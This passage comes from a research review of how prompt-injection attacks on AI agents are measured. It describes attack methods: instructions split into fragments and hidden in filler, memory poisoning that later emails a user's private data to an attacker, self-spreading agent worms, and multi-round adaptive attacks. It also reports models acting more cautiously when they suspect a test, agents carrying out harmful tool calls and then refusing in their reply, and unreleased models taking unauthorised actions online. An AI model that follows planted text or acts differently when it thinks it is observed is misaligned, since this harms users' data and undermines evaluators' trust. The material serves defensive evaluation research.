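| Local file (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
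| All channels, equal weight | 50.3% | 59.7% | 64.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |

The overall failure rate depends heavily on how many cases each channel contributes. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 of 169 cases, and 15 of those failures were in group chats.

The group-chat result comes at least partly from OpenClaw's software. By default, anyone in a group can address the agent, and OpenClaw passes the message to the model under the same role label as the owner's requests. It labels email and web pages as tool results instead. A simulation that delivered chat messages as tool results would have missed this fault.

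These cases may not count as indirect injections, because the attacker speaks to the agent directly and the owner need not have asked for anything. The repository attacks are also unusual, because the malicious code runs when the agent loads the package, even if the agent doesn't follow any planted text. The remaining 150 cases all use text planted in an email, file or tutorial. Claude Opus 4.6 failed one of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 31.

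Zhao and colleagues also built a two-layer defence. One layer scans incoming text for suspicious patterns before the model reads it. The other checks each tool call before it runs, and either allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex with this defence. On ordinary work, the defence sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

That is a good result for a narrow case. The researchers wrote seven rules specifically for this environment, covering sensitive resources such as wallet credentials, and did not test the defence with the other four models. They say the result is not evidence of general protection. They also counted an attack as stopped when the software referred it to a person, who might approve it.

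RedTeamCUA shows how much that assumption can matter. OpenAI's Operator, a computer-use agent, asks the user to confirm important actions and warns about suspected injections. Attacks succeeded in 7.6% of scenarios when Liao and colleagues assumed that the user would stop the attack at any such prompt, and in 30.9% when they assumed that the user would approve everything. They counted a scenario as a success if any of three runs succeeded. Most real users probably fall between these extremes, so testers should report both figures.

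The software around the model can raise or lower the measured attack success rate. In StakeBench, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised attack success by 27 percentage points in the browsing agent NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse. Faults in the test software can also distort results. After Shaw corrected four such faults, the attack success rate against a small model fell from a previously reported 62.8% to 0%, although the model had read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks.

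The way an agent calls its tools also matters. Chen and colleagues found that agents built on OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their reply. They suspect the agents requested several tool calls at once without considering the consequences of each. A test that let the model make only one call at a time might miss this behavior, and a judge that read only the final reply would miss it too.

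### Agents that never reach the attack

An agent can avoid an attack by failing before it reaches it. Wang and colleagues varied where BrowserUse started in a shopping task. Attacks succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started on the shop's home page and in 97.2% when it started at the planted text. The recorded runs suggest the difference came from agents failing before they reached the planted text.

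Liao and colleagues made the same comparison on 50 high-risk tasks, testing each agent both from the start of the task and from the page with the planted text.

| Agent | Success when starting at the planted text | Success when starting at the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 100% | 50% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 94% | 42% |
| Operator, user stops the attack when prompted | 46% | 10% |

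The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose these 50 tasks for their high success rates when agents started at the planted text. But their reading of the runs supports the explanation. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from the beginning, it failed to reach the planted text in 15 of the 50 tasks and tried but failed to complete the attack in 7. It ignored the planted text in only 3.

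Newer models got further through the tasks, which exposed them to more attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to reach the injected text in only two of 46 tasks, and the attack succeeded in 38 (83%). With Claude Opus 4.6, the attack success rate fell to 50% because the model recognised the attack in 25 of 50 tasks. The attack succeeded in the other 25.

Starting a test at the beginning of the task gives a better estimate of today's risk, but it can understate the risk from a more capable successor. Starting at the planted text isolates the agent's resistance to it. Gray Swan does this by replaying a recorded session up to the injection point. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that a model can behave unexpectedly when the recording came from a different model.

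### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves more cautiously when it suspects a test, its score will make it look safer than it is in use. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues studied this with six models and four injection tests: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, and two tests of web agents, DoomArena and WASP. When asked what a recorded run was for, the models classified more than half of the runs on every test as evaluations. On three of the tests, models also mentioned unprompted that they might be in a test.

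To test whether recognising an evaluation changes what a model does, the researchers added a hint to DoomArena stating that the run was an evaluation. Attack success fell by 10.9 percentage points, while an unrelated hint of the same length had no such effect. Average attack success on the original DoomArena was 22.3%, so if that was the starting point, the hint cut it by about half.

The researchers then built more realistic tasks, on which attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time. The increase can't be attributed to realism alone, because they also designed the new tasks to be harder to resist. The experiment with the hint is better evidence about recognition, although it shows the effect of making a test more obvious rather than undetectable.

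Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model more cautious. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. Increasing awareness made the models comply with harmful requests more often, perhaps because they were trying to please the examiner or assumed there would be no consequences. But reducing awareness could also increase compliance, especially in Qwen3. These requests came from the user, so the results may not apply to planted instructions. The DoomArena result is more direct evidence about injection, and it suggests that agents look safer when they recognize a test.

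A model may suspect a test because the environment looks artificial or because the task itself is suspicious. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a way to separate these causes. Researchers took tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code and ran them in a test environment. Since the tasks were real, any increase in suspicion had to come from the environment. The researchers note that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable when a test involves high-stakes work that models don't normally do.

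A model's suspicion of the planted text is less of a problem in injection tests, because the model should suspect the same text in real use. Fake-looking addresses and nearly empty inboxes are worse, since they could make a model cautious for reasons that would be absent in a real deployment. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) addresses this by running the model inside the software that customers use. It also describes earlier work in which researchers took real conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model continue them. Models suspected a test in these continued conversations about as often as in ordinary use.

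### Live or simulated environments

Testing on real services preserves details that a simulation may leave out, such as how OpenClaw labels group messages, but mistakes can hurt people outside the test. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites an Anthropic report in which unreleased models, tested without cyber safeguards, took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In some cases another organisation had misconfigured the test environment, and in others it had deliberately allowed internet access. Controlled accounts like those in LivePI reduce the danger but don't eliminate it, because the agent still has a working email account and a command line.

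RedTeamCUA puts the agent on a real Linux desktop inside a virtual machine, which testers can restore to a saved state after each run. The agent's browser opens private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, so a leaked file stays inside the test environment.

DTap extends this approach to more than 50 simulated services in 14 fields, including copies of Gmail, PayPal, Slack and Salesforce. The services' tools have the same names, descriptions and input formats as the official versions, or as widely used community versions where no official one exists. Testers can reset a service to any saved state, replay an attack exactly and run many copies at once. Covering many fields is useful because an agent's weaknesses vary by field. In indirect attacks on Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate was zero in research tasks, 7.1% in finance and 56% in coding.

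Chen and colleagues report that building all this took about 16,000 hours of work by 17 specialists over 20 months, plus $120,000 in model usage. LivePI used existing services instead of building copies, but its researchers had to restore the user's files before each run and delete the malicious tutorials afterwards. Live services can also change between runs. Zhao and colleagues say their study still lacks repeated runs and confidence intervals, which are easier to obtain in a simulation.

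Simulation is therefore better for large comparisons and repeated measurements. Testers can then run a smaller live test, with the product's real permissions and accounts they control, to look for faults in the connections between the agent and its services.

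## Tests in which the attack unfolds over several steps

The simplest injection test plants one complete instruction and checks whether the agent's next action carries it out, so it misses attacks that unfold over several steps. An attacker can split an instruction between two documents so that neither looks harmful alone, or get it into the agent's long-term memory, where it may take effect weeks later. After a refusal, the attacker can try again with different text. When several agents work together, one can pass the planted text to another inside an ordinary summary.

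A single-step test misses harm that takes several tool calls in a particular order. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) builds chains of tool calls that each look harmless, with the harm apparent only at the last one. Its attacker talks to the agent directly, but planted content can work the same way. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, confirmed on a commercial coding agent. A tool's reply falsely stated that an earlier refund had never arrived, and three steps later the agent paid the refund again while finishing its report as requested.

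Multi-step attacks have become more common. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) sorts known incidents and demonstrations by attack stage. The earliest, from 2023, had two or three stages, and some later ones had five.

### Scoring an attack stage by stage

In the inbox example, the attacker gets away with the theft only if four things happen. The agent reads the planted email, adopts its goal and completes the action, and the user does not notice. If each rate counts only the runs that got through the stage before, the overall rate is their product:

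P(unnoticed harm) = P(reads) × P(adopts | reads) × P(completes | adopts) × P(user does not notice | completes)

The vertical bar means "given that". With invented rates of 80%, 30%, 50% and 60%, the result is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.072, or 7.2%. If the developer switches to a model that is better at using tools and completes 95% of the actions it starts, the result rises to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.137, or 13.7%, even though the agent is no easier to persuade.

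| Stage | Rate, first model | Runs left out of 1,000 | Rate, more capable model | Runs left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the planted text | 80% | 800 | 80% | 800 |
| Agent adopts its goal | 30% | 240 | 30% | 240 |
| Agent completes the action | 50% | 120 | 95% | 228 |
| User does not notice | 60% | 72 | 60% | 137 |

The stage rates show that the new model does not follow planted instructions more readily than the old one, though the bottom row alone could suggest that it does. The old model scored well partly because it was less competent.

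Estimating the rate at each stage takes many runs. If the tester had run the first model 100 times instead of 1,000, only about 12 runs would have reached the last stage, too few to estimate how often users notice. Many tests omit the last stage, although some competitions score concealment.

### The gap between starting and finishing

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured two of these stages in browsing agents. It used working copies of Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab, and let the attacker write only what an ordinary member could, such as a new issue, post or comment. The 21 attacker goals include deleting the user's project and changing the email address on their account. Pairing each goal with two simple user tasks and two styles of planted text gave 84 test cases.

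A language model read each run and judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task. A program then checked the website to see whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. The last column below shows the rate at which agents achieved the attacker's goal divided by the rate at which they were diverted.

| Model and agent software | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | Completed, as a share of diverted |
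|---|---|---|---|
| o1, tool-calling loop | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool-calling loop | 53.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, browsing with marked screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% |

A lenient model judge could account for some of the gap, but the researchers also labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand in 21 of the cases. In nearly half of these, its first action after reading the planted text served the attacker. It then sometimes returned to the user's task, and often clicked on something irrelevant while still reasoning about how to achieve the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". The best of these agents at ordinary web tasks, o1, also completed the most attacks, but only 14 of 84.

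The planted text that diverts an agent most often can be less likely to achieve the attacker's goal. One style of planted text hid the attacker's instruction inside a link's address, and the other stated it openly. With o1, the link diverted the agent in 97.6% of cases but achieved the goal in only 9.5%. The open instruction diverted the agent in 73.8% of cases and achieved the goal in 23.8%, so a tester who chose attacks by how often they divert the agent would have picked the one that achieved the goal less often.

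More capable agents have closed much of this gap, and better attacks have closed some of it. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes a program that revises its attacks after watching the agent. On goals comparable to WASP's, its attacks succeeded from start to finish in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for WASP's fixed text. The comparison favours MUZZLE because the researchers chose goals on which it had already succeeded. Still, it suggests that weak attack text and weak agents had both limited the earlier completion rates.

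Liao and colleagues' test of computer-use agents provides the clearest evidence on capability. Lack of skill did little to protect Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better only because it recognised more of the attacks.

In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same shift towards resisting at the start. They tested eight models as browsing agents on nine simulated websites and recorded whether the agent clicked a planted button or link, and whether the attacker's change to the website was still in place at the end. GPT-4o clicked in 74.6% of runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 4.1% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 1.9%. Both newer models carried out the attacker's goal in about a third of runs when the attacker could add text to the user's own request, so they were capable of at least some of these actions.

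The low click rates may not hold against a better attacker, since a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the attacks. The gap between starting an attack and completing it also depends on the test. When Huang and colleagues planted pop-ups, GPT-4o clicked in 83.3% of runs and the attack succeeded in 42.3%, about half as many. In WASP, GPT-4o ran on the same family of agent software but finished about one in twelve of the attacks it started.

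Many attacks on small models still fail partway through. *AgentHijack* (2026) tests computer-use agents by placing a specially computed patch in an image they see. Across 600 cases, the model wrote the attacker's target text in 84.5%, the surrounding software accepted the output as a valid action in 47.0%, and the environment changed as the attacker intended in 20.3%. One model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, wrote the target text every time but never changed the environment. It would have appeared completely vulnerable in a test that checked only the model's output.

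### Instructions split into fragments

Filters and cautious models look for text that reads like an attack. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent will assemble an instruction that appears nowhere in full. They split each malicious instruction into two incomplete fragments, hid these in thousands of tokens of filler, and added a cue that led the agent to combine them. The cue named no action, target or data. After each failed attack, one model scored how far the agent had got and another rewrote the fragments and the cue.

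The researchers tested seven models on email, GitHub and Slack tasks, with 81 scenarios per model. With 8,000 tokens of filler, the attack succeeded in 61.4% of scenarios on average. The same kind of search succeeded in 32.8% when the instruction was left whole, and fragments not adapted to the target succeeded in 5.1%.

Results varied widely between models. Splitting the instruction raised attack success from 9.9% to 71.6% for Qwen-3.6-27B but made almost no difference for GPT-4.1 (56.8% and 58.0%). GPT-5.6-Luna was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 8.6%. Against Ministral-3-14B, an older search method that keeps the instruction whole succeeded 84.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the split instruction.

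To find out whether the splitting or the filler mattered, Lee and colleagues separated them on the four models where the attack had gained most:

| Planted text | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Fragments and cue | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Neither change helped the attacker on its own. Earlier work had found that models may comply with a harmful request they piece together from a long text, even when they refuse the same request stated directly. That finding fits these results but doesn't explain why fragments without filler failed every time. When the researchers removed both fragments from successful attacks, all of those attacks failed, so the cue was not itself a hidden instruction.

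In these tests, both fragments were in the same retrieved content. Lee and colleagues also placed them in separate tool outputs, which is closer to an attacker planting half an instruction in each of two emails. This attack succeeded in 40.7% of scenarios with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. The separated version also repeated each fragment three times and opened with text encouraging the agent to remember related information, which made success somewhat more likely. Success rates again varied widely between models, from zero against GPT-5.6-Luna to 96.3% against Ministral-3-14B with the longer filler.

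Each search could run the target agent up to 129 times, so the high rates apply to an attacker who can test attacks on a copy of the agent first. The 5.1% figure is a better guide for an attacker who gets one try with untested fragments.

### Pressure over several rounds

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. They wrote 21 scenarios, such as a reviewer reading a rebuttal that contains false claims of authority, and had one language model attack another for up to 15 rounds. The attacking model had access to every earlier attempt and reply, while the defending model started afresh each round, like an agent that opens each email in a new session.

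The same three models took both roles, in 945 contests. The table gives the share of contests the attacker won.

| Defending model | Won in the first round | Won within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' version in the ICML 2026 conference programme gives a slightly higher range for the later rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. By either set of figures, a test that scored only the first round would have found almost no successful attacks. The success rate was still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to save computing costs.

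More attempts would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing, so the researchers ran a control on three scenarios and found that the gain came from learning. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one that also had 15 attempts but could not see the earlier ones or the replies won none of 36.

When the defending model also remembered the earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%, so the attacker was not succeeding by wearing the defender down. With attack instructions written for a continuing conversation, the rate fell to 14.8%. Apparently, a model recognises an attack more easily when it can see that it has just refused a similar request. Testers should therefore handle sessions as the deployment does, because an assistant that starts a new session for each message is easier to attack than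 one that remembers the conversation.

Averages over the 21 scenarios also hide the models' opposite weaknesses. In a repeat with 60 contests per model and scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 gave away a previous user's password in 30, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini accepted the forged authority in 26, while GPT-5.4 did so once and Opus never did. Adding a prompt paragraph telling models to distrust later additions that contradict the main text eliminated the forged-authority failures but had no effect on the password leaks.

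Only 11 of the scenarios involve indirect injection. The defending models had no tools and lost by writing a forbidden output, such as an approval, so the results measure whether a model adopts the attacker's goal but not whether an agent could complete it.

### Memory poisoning

Many assistants now save facts about the user from one session to the next. If an attacker plants text in that store, the agent may act on it long after the email that carried it has left the agent's input. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trojan Hippo Bench* on a simulated email assistant with four kinds of memory.

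The attack has two stages. First, the assistant reads an email from the attacker while helping with the inbox and stores the planted text in its memory. Then, when the user brings up a sensitive subject such as tax or health in a later session, the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if all the personal information in the message reached the attacker's address.

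Even with 100 ordinary sessions in between, attacks succeeded in up to 100% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% against GPT-5-mini, depending on the kind of memory. A test that ended with the first session would have missed the attack, because in that session the agent read an email and did nothing wrong.

These rates are for a well-prepared attacker who knows the assistant's instructions, tools and type of memory, and who refines the email through up to 40 rounds of automated search. However, Das and colleagues tested the finished attacks in an environment that the search had not used, so the rates do not merely reflect attacks fitted to one mailbox.

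Four defences that restrict the assistant's memory cut attack success to 0–5% in most set-ups. How much they reduced the assistant's usefulness depended on the user's work. For example, a rule that kept email content out of memory would hardly affect someone who wants help with drafting, but would be a serious loss to someone who expects the assistant to remember travel dates from a booking confirmation.

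How the text gets into memory affects the result. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) planted text directly in an agent's memory before the run, and DeepSeek's chat model never acted on it in 24 runs. When similar text arrived in a tool's output, the same model acted on it in all 8 runs. Writing directly to memory also assumes access that an outsider sending email would lack. It also bypassed a filter that checked only what the agent tried to save.

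### Spread between agents

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes later demonstrations of attacks that spread like Greshake and colleagues' self-copying email. Morris II spread among email assistants, and Prompt Infection spread between language models that exchange messages directly.

When one agent hands work to another, the final outcome doesn't show which of them stopped an attack. Wang put a unique random string in the planted text and tracked where it went. The first agent read a web page and saved a summary, and the second read the summary and sent a report. With GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek as both agents, the string appeared in both the summary and the report in all 8 runs per model. With GPT-5-mini, it did so in 3 of 20 runs.

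With two Claude models, the marker never got into the summary in 40 runs. The second agent never faced the attack, so the runs are not evidence that it would have resisted. It might fail in a system where a different model writes the summaries. The method can also miss an attack that gets through, because a summary could drop the marker and keep the instruction in other words.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a full cycle of infection in OpenClaw, the open-source agent that also appears in LivePI. The victim agent writes the attacker's text into its own configuration file, runs the attacker's command when it restarts, and passes the text to other agents in a shared chat. The text arrived through a web link, an add-on package or a direct chat message. All three stages succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and in 82% of the trials that used the add-on. Like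 LivePI's group chats, the direct message isn't strictly an indirect injection.

Agents sometimes skipped a stage of the attack. With Kimi-K2.5, the text reached the configuration file in 65% of trials, the command ran in 48%, and the agent passed the text on in 55%. Some agents therefore passed the text on without running the command, so blocking dangerous commands would not have stopped the spread.

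Those stage scores can also mislead, because each is a share of all trials. Multiplying them, as in the inbox example, would give 17%, but the true rate for all three together was 40%. Stage rates can be multiplied only if each is measured among the trials in which the attack succeeded at the previous stage.

Retries helped the attacker here too. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% within three. Chance is enough to explain the rise, since three independent attempts, each with a 54% chance of success, would succeed at least once 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that repeated contact wears down a model's defences.

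The researchers let the infection pass along chains of up to five agents to see how far it would spread. It reached 4.8 agents on average through the add-on and 4.1 through the web link, both of which deliver an exact copy. It reached only 3.0 through direct messages, because each agent reworded the text and weakened it. The researchers also project an outbreak across 40,000 agents, but they assume that every infected agent meets five others in each cycle. Isolating the agent in a sandbox stopped the attack completely.

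### Designing a scenario with checkpoints

A checkpoint is an event that a program can detect and that shows how far an attack has got. Testers need to choose the checkpoints before the first run, or they may be tempted to fit them to what the agent happened to do. For an attack through memory on the inbox assistant, they might be:

| Stage | What the program looks for |
|---|---|
| Agent reads the text | The planted email appears in a tool's output |
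| Text enters memory | A new memory entry contains the attacker's address or instruction |
| Agent adopts the goal | In a later session, the agent prepares a message to that address |
| Agent completes the action | The outgoing mail contains the user's private details |
| User does not notice | The agent's reply gives no sign of the extra message |

The third row is the hardest to measure because nobody can directly observe whether an agent has adopted a goal. Evtimov and colleagues used a model to judge this from the run, while Huang and colleagues counted clicks on a planted button. Clicks are easier to verify, but an agent may click to see what the button does or to close a pop-up, and then ignore what follows. Rates for this stage are therefore rarely comparable across tests.

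The usual control runs, in which the user requests the harmful action or nobody plants anything, should cover every checkpoint as well as the final outcome. Test runs should also continue after the agent finishes the user's task, because some attacks happen only then. In Wang's tests, GPT-4o-mini typically acted on the planted text one step after reading it, but DeepSeek sometimes took up to 12 steps and finished the user's task first.

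Checking only the final state can also miss harm. An agent may change an account setting and then change it back, so Huang and colleagues separately recorded any harm that occurred during a run but was gone by the end. Reversing the change may undo the damage from an altered setting, but it wouldn't for a leaked password.

A single success criterion can also hide whether the agent completed the user's task. *WebTrap* (2026), which reuses WASP's attacker goals, reports how often the attacker succeeds, how often the user's task is completed, and how often both happen in the same run. The last figure matters most for attacks that the user is unlikely to notice.

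If few runs reach a late stage, testers can save the environment at a checkpoint and start more runs from there. This gives better estimates for the later stages, provided the saved history came from the same agent.

Stages are hard to compare between agents because agents plan differently. One agent may open every email before doing anything else, while another searches for the two it needs and never reads the attacker's. An agent that keeps everything in its current input instead of writing notes to memory never triggers the memory checkpoint. An agent that requests several tool calls at once can pass two checkpoints in a single step.

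Even with identical checkpoints, each agent's rates for later steps are based on a different set of scenarios. Suppose agent A starts only 20 short attacks and finishes 18, a completion rate of 90%. Agent B also finishes 18 of those 20, but it starts 40 long attacks too and finishes 12, so its overall rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. B looks less able to carry out attacks, although it finished as many of the shared attacks as A and did more harm overall. For a fair comparison of completion rates, testers have to use only the scenarios that both agents started, or start both agents from the same saved point.

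*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) uses an extreme form of the second approach. It tests models on isolated moments from an agent's work, because whole runs are difficult to model when the order of an agent's steps is unpredictable. Every model therefore faces the same decision, but only complete runs can measure how often each agent would have reached that moment on its own.

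## Why the same test gives different results, and how to count them

Two complete runs of the same scenario can end differently. In the inbox example, the agent may forward the private messages in one run and only write the summary in the next, even though the tester changed nothing. With one run per scenario, a tester can't distinguish an agent that follows the injected instructions every time from one that follows them one time in ten. Many tests still run each scenario only once. In INFUSE, for example, Nguyen and colleagues collected a single run for each combination of model, task and attack.

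### Where the variation comes from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. At temperature zero, it should always pick the most likely one. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between runs on 500 ordinary coding tasks with no attacks. They ran three models in two kinds of agent software at two temperatures, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical repetitions.

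Temperature zero didn't remove the variation, because rounding in the hardware's arithmetic depends on things like how the server groups requests. In one pair of runs at that setting, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and a whole folder in the other. The first run put its fix in the wrong place, while the second solved the task. Runs typically split within the first 1% of their length, so a small difference has nearly the whole run to grow.

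Early choices about tools matter most when a task spans several applications. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in business software. On an expense task, one Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The paper attributes such swings to decisions like which application to open first.

Variation can also be concentrated in a few tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) fixed the model versions, set the temperature to zero and replaced the real clock with a simulated one. Repeated runs all had the same outcome in 86.6% of 733 model-task pairs. Most of the disagreement came from eight tasks with tight time or rate limits, where the agents' strategies varied. Extra runs are most useful on scenarios like these.

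The environment can change too. Live web pages change from week to week, and in some of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios a language model generates the tool outputs, so the same call can return different text. Other tests use a language model to play the user. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated whole runs three times with a fresh simulated user, and the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When a model judge scored the same set of recorded runs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three repetitions give only rough estimates, but the judge seems to add about as much noise as everything else.

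Judges also make errors that don't average out. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested ways of getting chat models to answer harmful requests, including translating the request into a less widely spoken language. A program that looked for refusal phrases counted this method as successful in 96.0% of cases, while a model judge counted it as successful in 2.7%. Of the 50 final responses the researchers read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

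Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of judge errors:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. But it measures a success rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because it more often mistakes failures for successes on the first and successes for failures on the second. False positives distort the measured rate most when the true rate is low. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, and the judge catches 95% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures, the measured rate is 2.9%, and about two thirds of the attacks counted as successes actually failed.

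Finally, the model may change without notice. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that most providers either offer no way to fix the model's random choices or don't keep them fixed when they change their servers. Settings the tester controls can matter even more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that attackers hijacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the first attempt in 17.7% of coding tests under one thinking setting and 29.9% under the other.

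### Whether the agent read the planted text

An agent may complete its task without ever encountering the injected content. If the tester records only whether the agent sent out private messages, that run looks the same as one in which the agent resisted the attack.

Testers can avoid this by recording exposure, meaning whether the planted text reached the model's input, and reporting two rates:

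overall success rate = share of runs with exposure × success rate given exposure

Liao and colleagues' test of computer-use agents shows how much the two can differ. They ran each agent from the start of the task and sorted the outcomes by hand. The last column here is their count of successful attacks divided by the number of tasks in which the agent reached the planted text.

| Agent | Tasks | Never reached the text | Attack succeeded, all tasks | Attack succeeded, given exposure |
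|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, user approves everything | 50 | 11 | 42% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 15 | 50% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50 | 11 | 48% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 2 | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a slightly worse overall rate than Claude Opus 4. When only runs in which the agent encountered the injection are counted, Claude Opus 4.6 is better by 12 points and has the lowest rate of the five agents. The order of Operator and Claude Opus 4.6 also reverses. With about 50 tasks per agent, differences of a few points could be chance, but Liao and colleagues' counts show that an agent can get a lower overall rate just by getting lost more often before it reaches the injection.

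Both rates are needed. As Zhang and colleagues point out, someone who plants text can't control whether or when an agent reads it, so the overall rate is closer to the current risk from that attacker. The rate given exposure is a better measure of resistance, although agents that miss different tasks face different sets of attacks.

It is usually easy to record whether an agent was exposed to the planted text. The INFUSE software logs every file or other object the agent reads, and a tester can search the tool outputs for the text. This is harder with agents that work from screenshots, because the text can be on a page but below the visible part. In its browser tests, Anthropic reports successes as a share of the attacks each model encountered, because models take different routes through a website.

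### Full runs and prefilled conversations

Testers can also guarantee exposure by recording a conversation up to the moment when the agent reads the planted text, then giving the recording to the model as if it were its own history. Dziemian and colleagues gave the model a recorded conversation with the attack in its last part, followed by one turn in which it could make several tool calls.

Fixing the history removes the variation in how agents reach the injected text. Every model faces the same situation, and the tester doesn't have to run the earlier steps. Some randomness remains, because the model still samples its tokens and the tools or judge may vary. Even with this setup, many attacks that had worked once failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model.

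A test with a prefilled conversation also can't measure how often the agent would have opened that email, or whether it would have finished the user's task first. A single turn leaves no time for an attack that takes effect later. The prefilled history may also influence the result. Dziemian and colleagues built their coding scenarios from authentic coding sessions, and suggest that models resisted attacks better in those scenarios because the sessions resembled the models' safety training.

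A hundred runs from one prefilled conversation all sample the same situation. If something in that conversation makes the model suspicious, all hundred runs share the flaw. Using several recorded conversations per scenario, preferably from the agent under test, would reduce the problem.

### Success within k attempts

An attacker who can send many emails needs only one to work. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

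P(success within *k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues calculate that when *p* is 1%, the attacker has about a 60% chance of success within 90 attempts. The attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. If one planted web page reaches 1,000 agents and has a 0.1% chance of hijacking each, it has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one.

Scenarios differ in how vulnerable they are. For *n* scenarios with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the average is:

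average success within *k* = (1/*n*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*]

Putting the average *p* into the simple formula usually gives a higher answer. Suppose two agents both average a 10% attack success rate on a single-attempt test. If the first agent's probability is 10% in every scenario, ten attempts succeed at least once in 65% of scenarios. If the attack always works on the second agent in one scenario out of ten and never in the others, ten attempts succeed in only 10% of scenarios, and a thousand attempts would give the same result.

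Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in Llama 2 chat models. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at various settings. As the temperature rose, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the very highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts increased. Many requests that had almost no chance of success at lower temperatures had a small chance at higher ones, which was enough to produce successes over 49 attempts.

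Testers who have run a scenario *m* times can estimate success within *k* attempts without assuming a value for *p*, as long as *k* is no larger than *m*. If *c* of the runs succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success:

estimate = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 2 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 3, this gives 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed 20% into the simple formula gives 49%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

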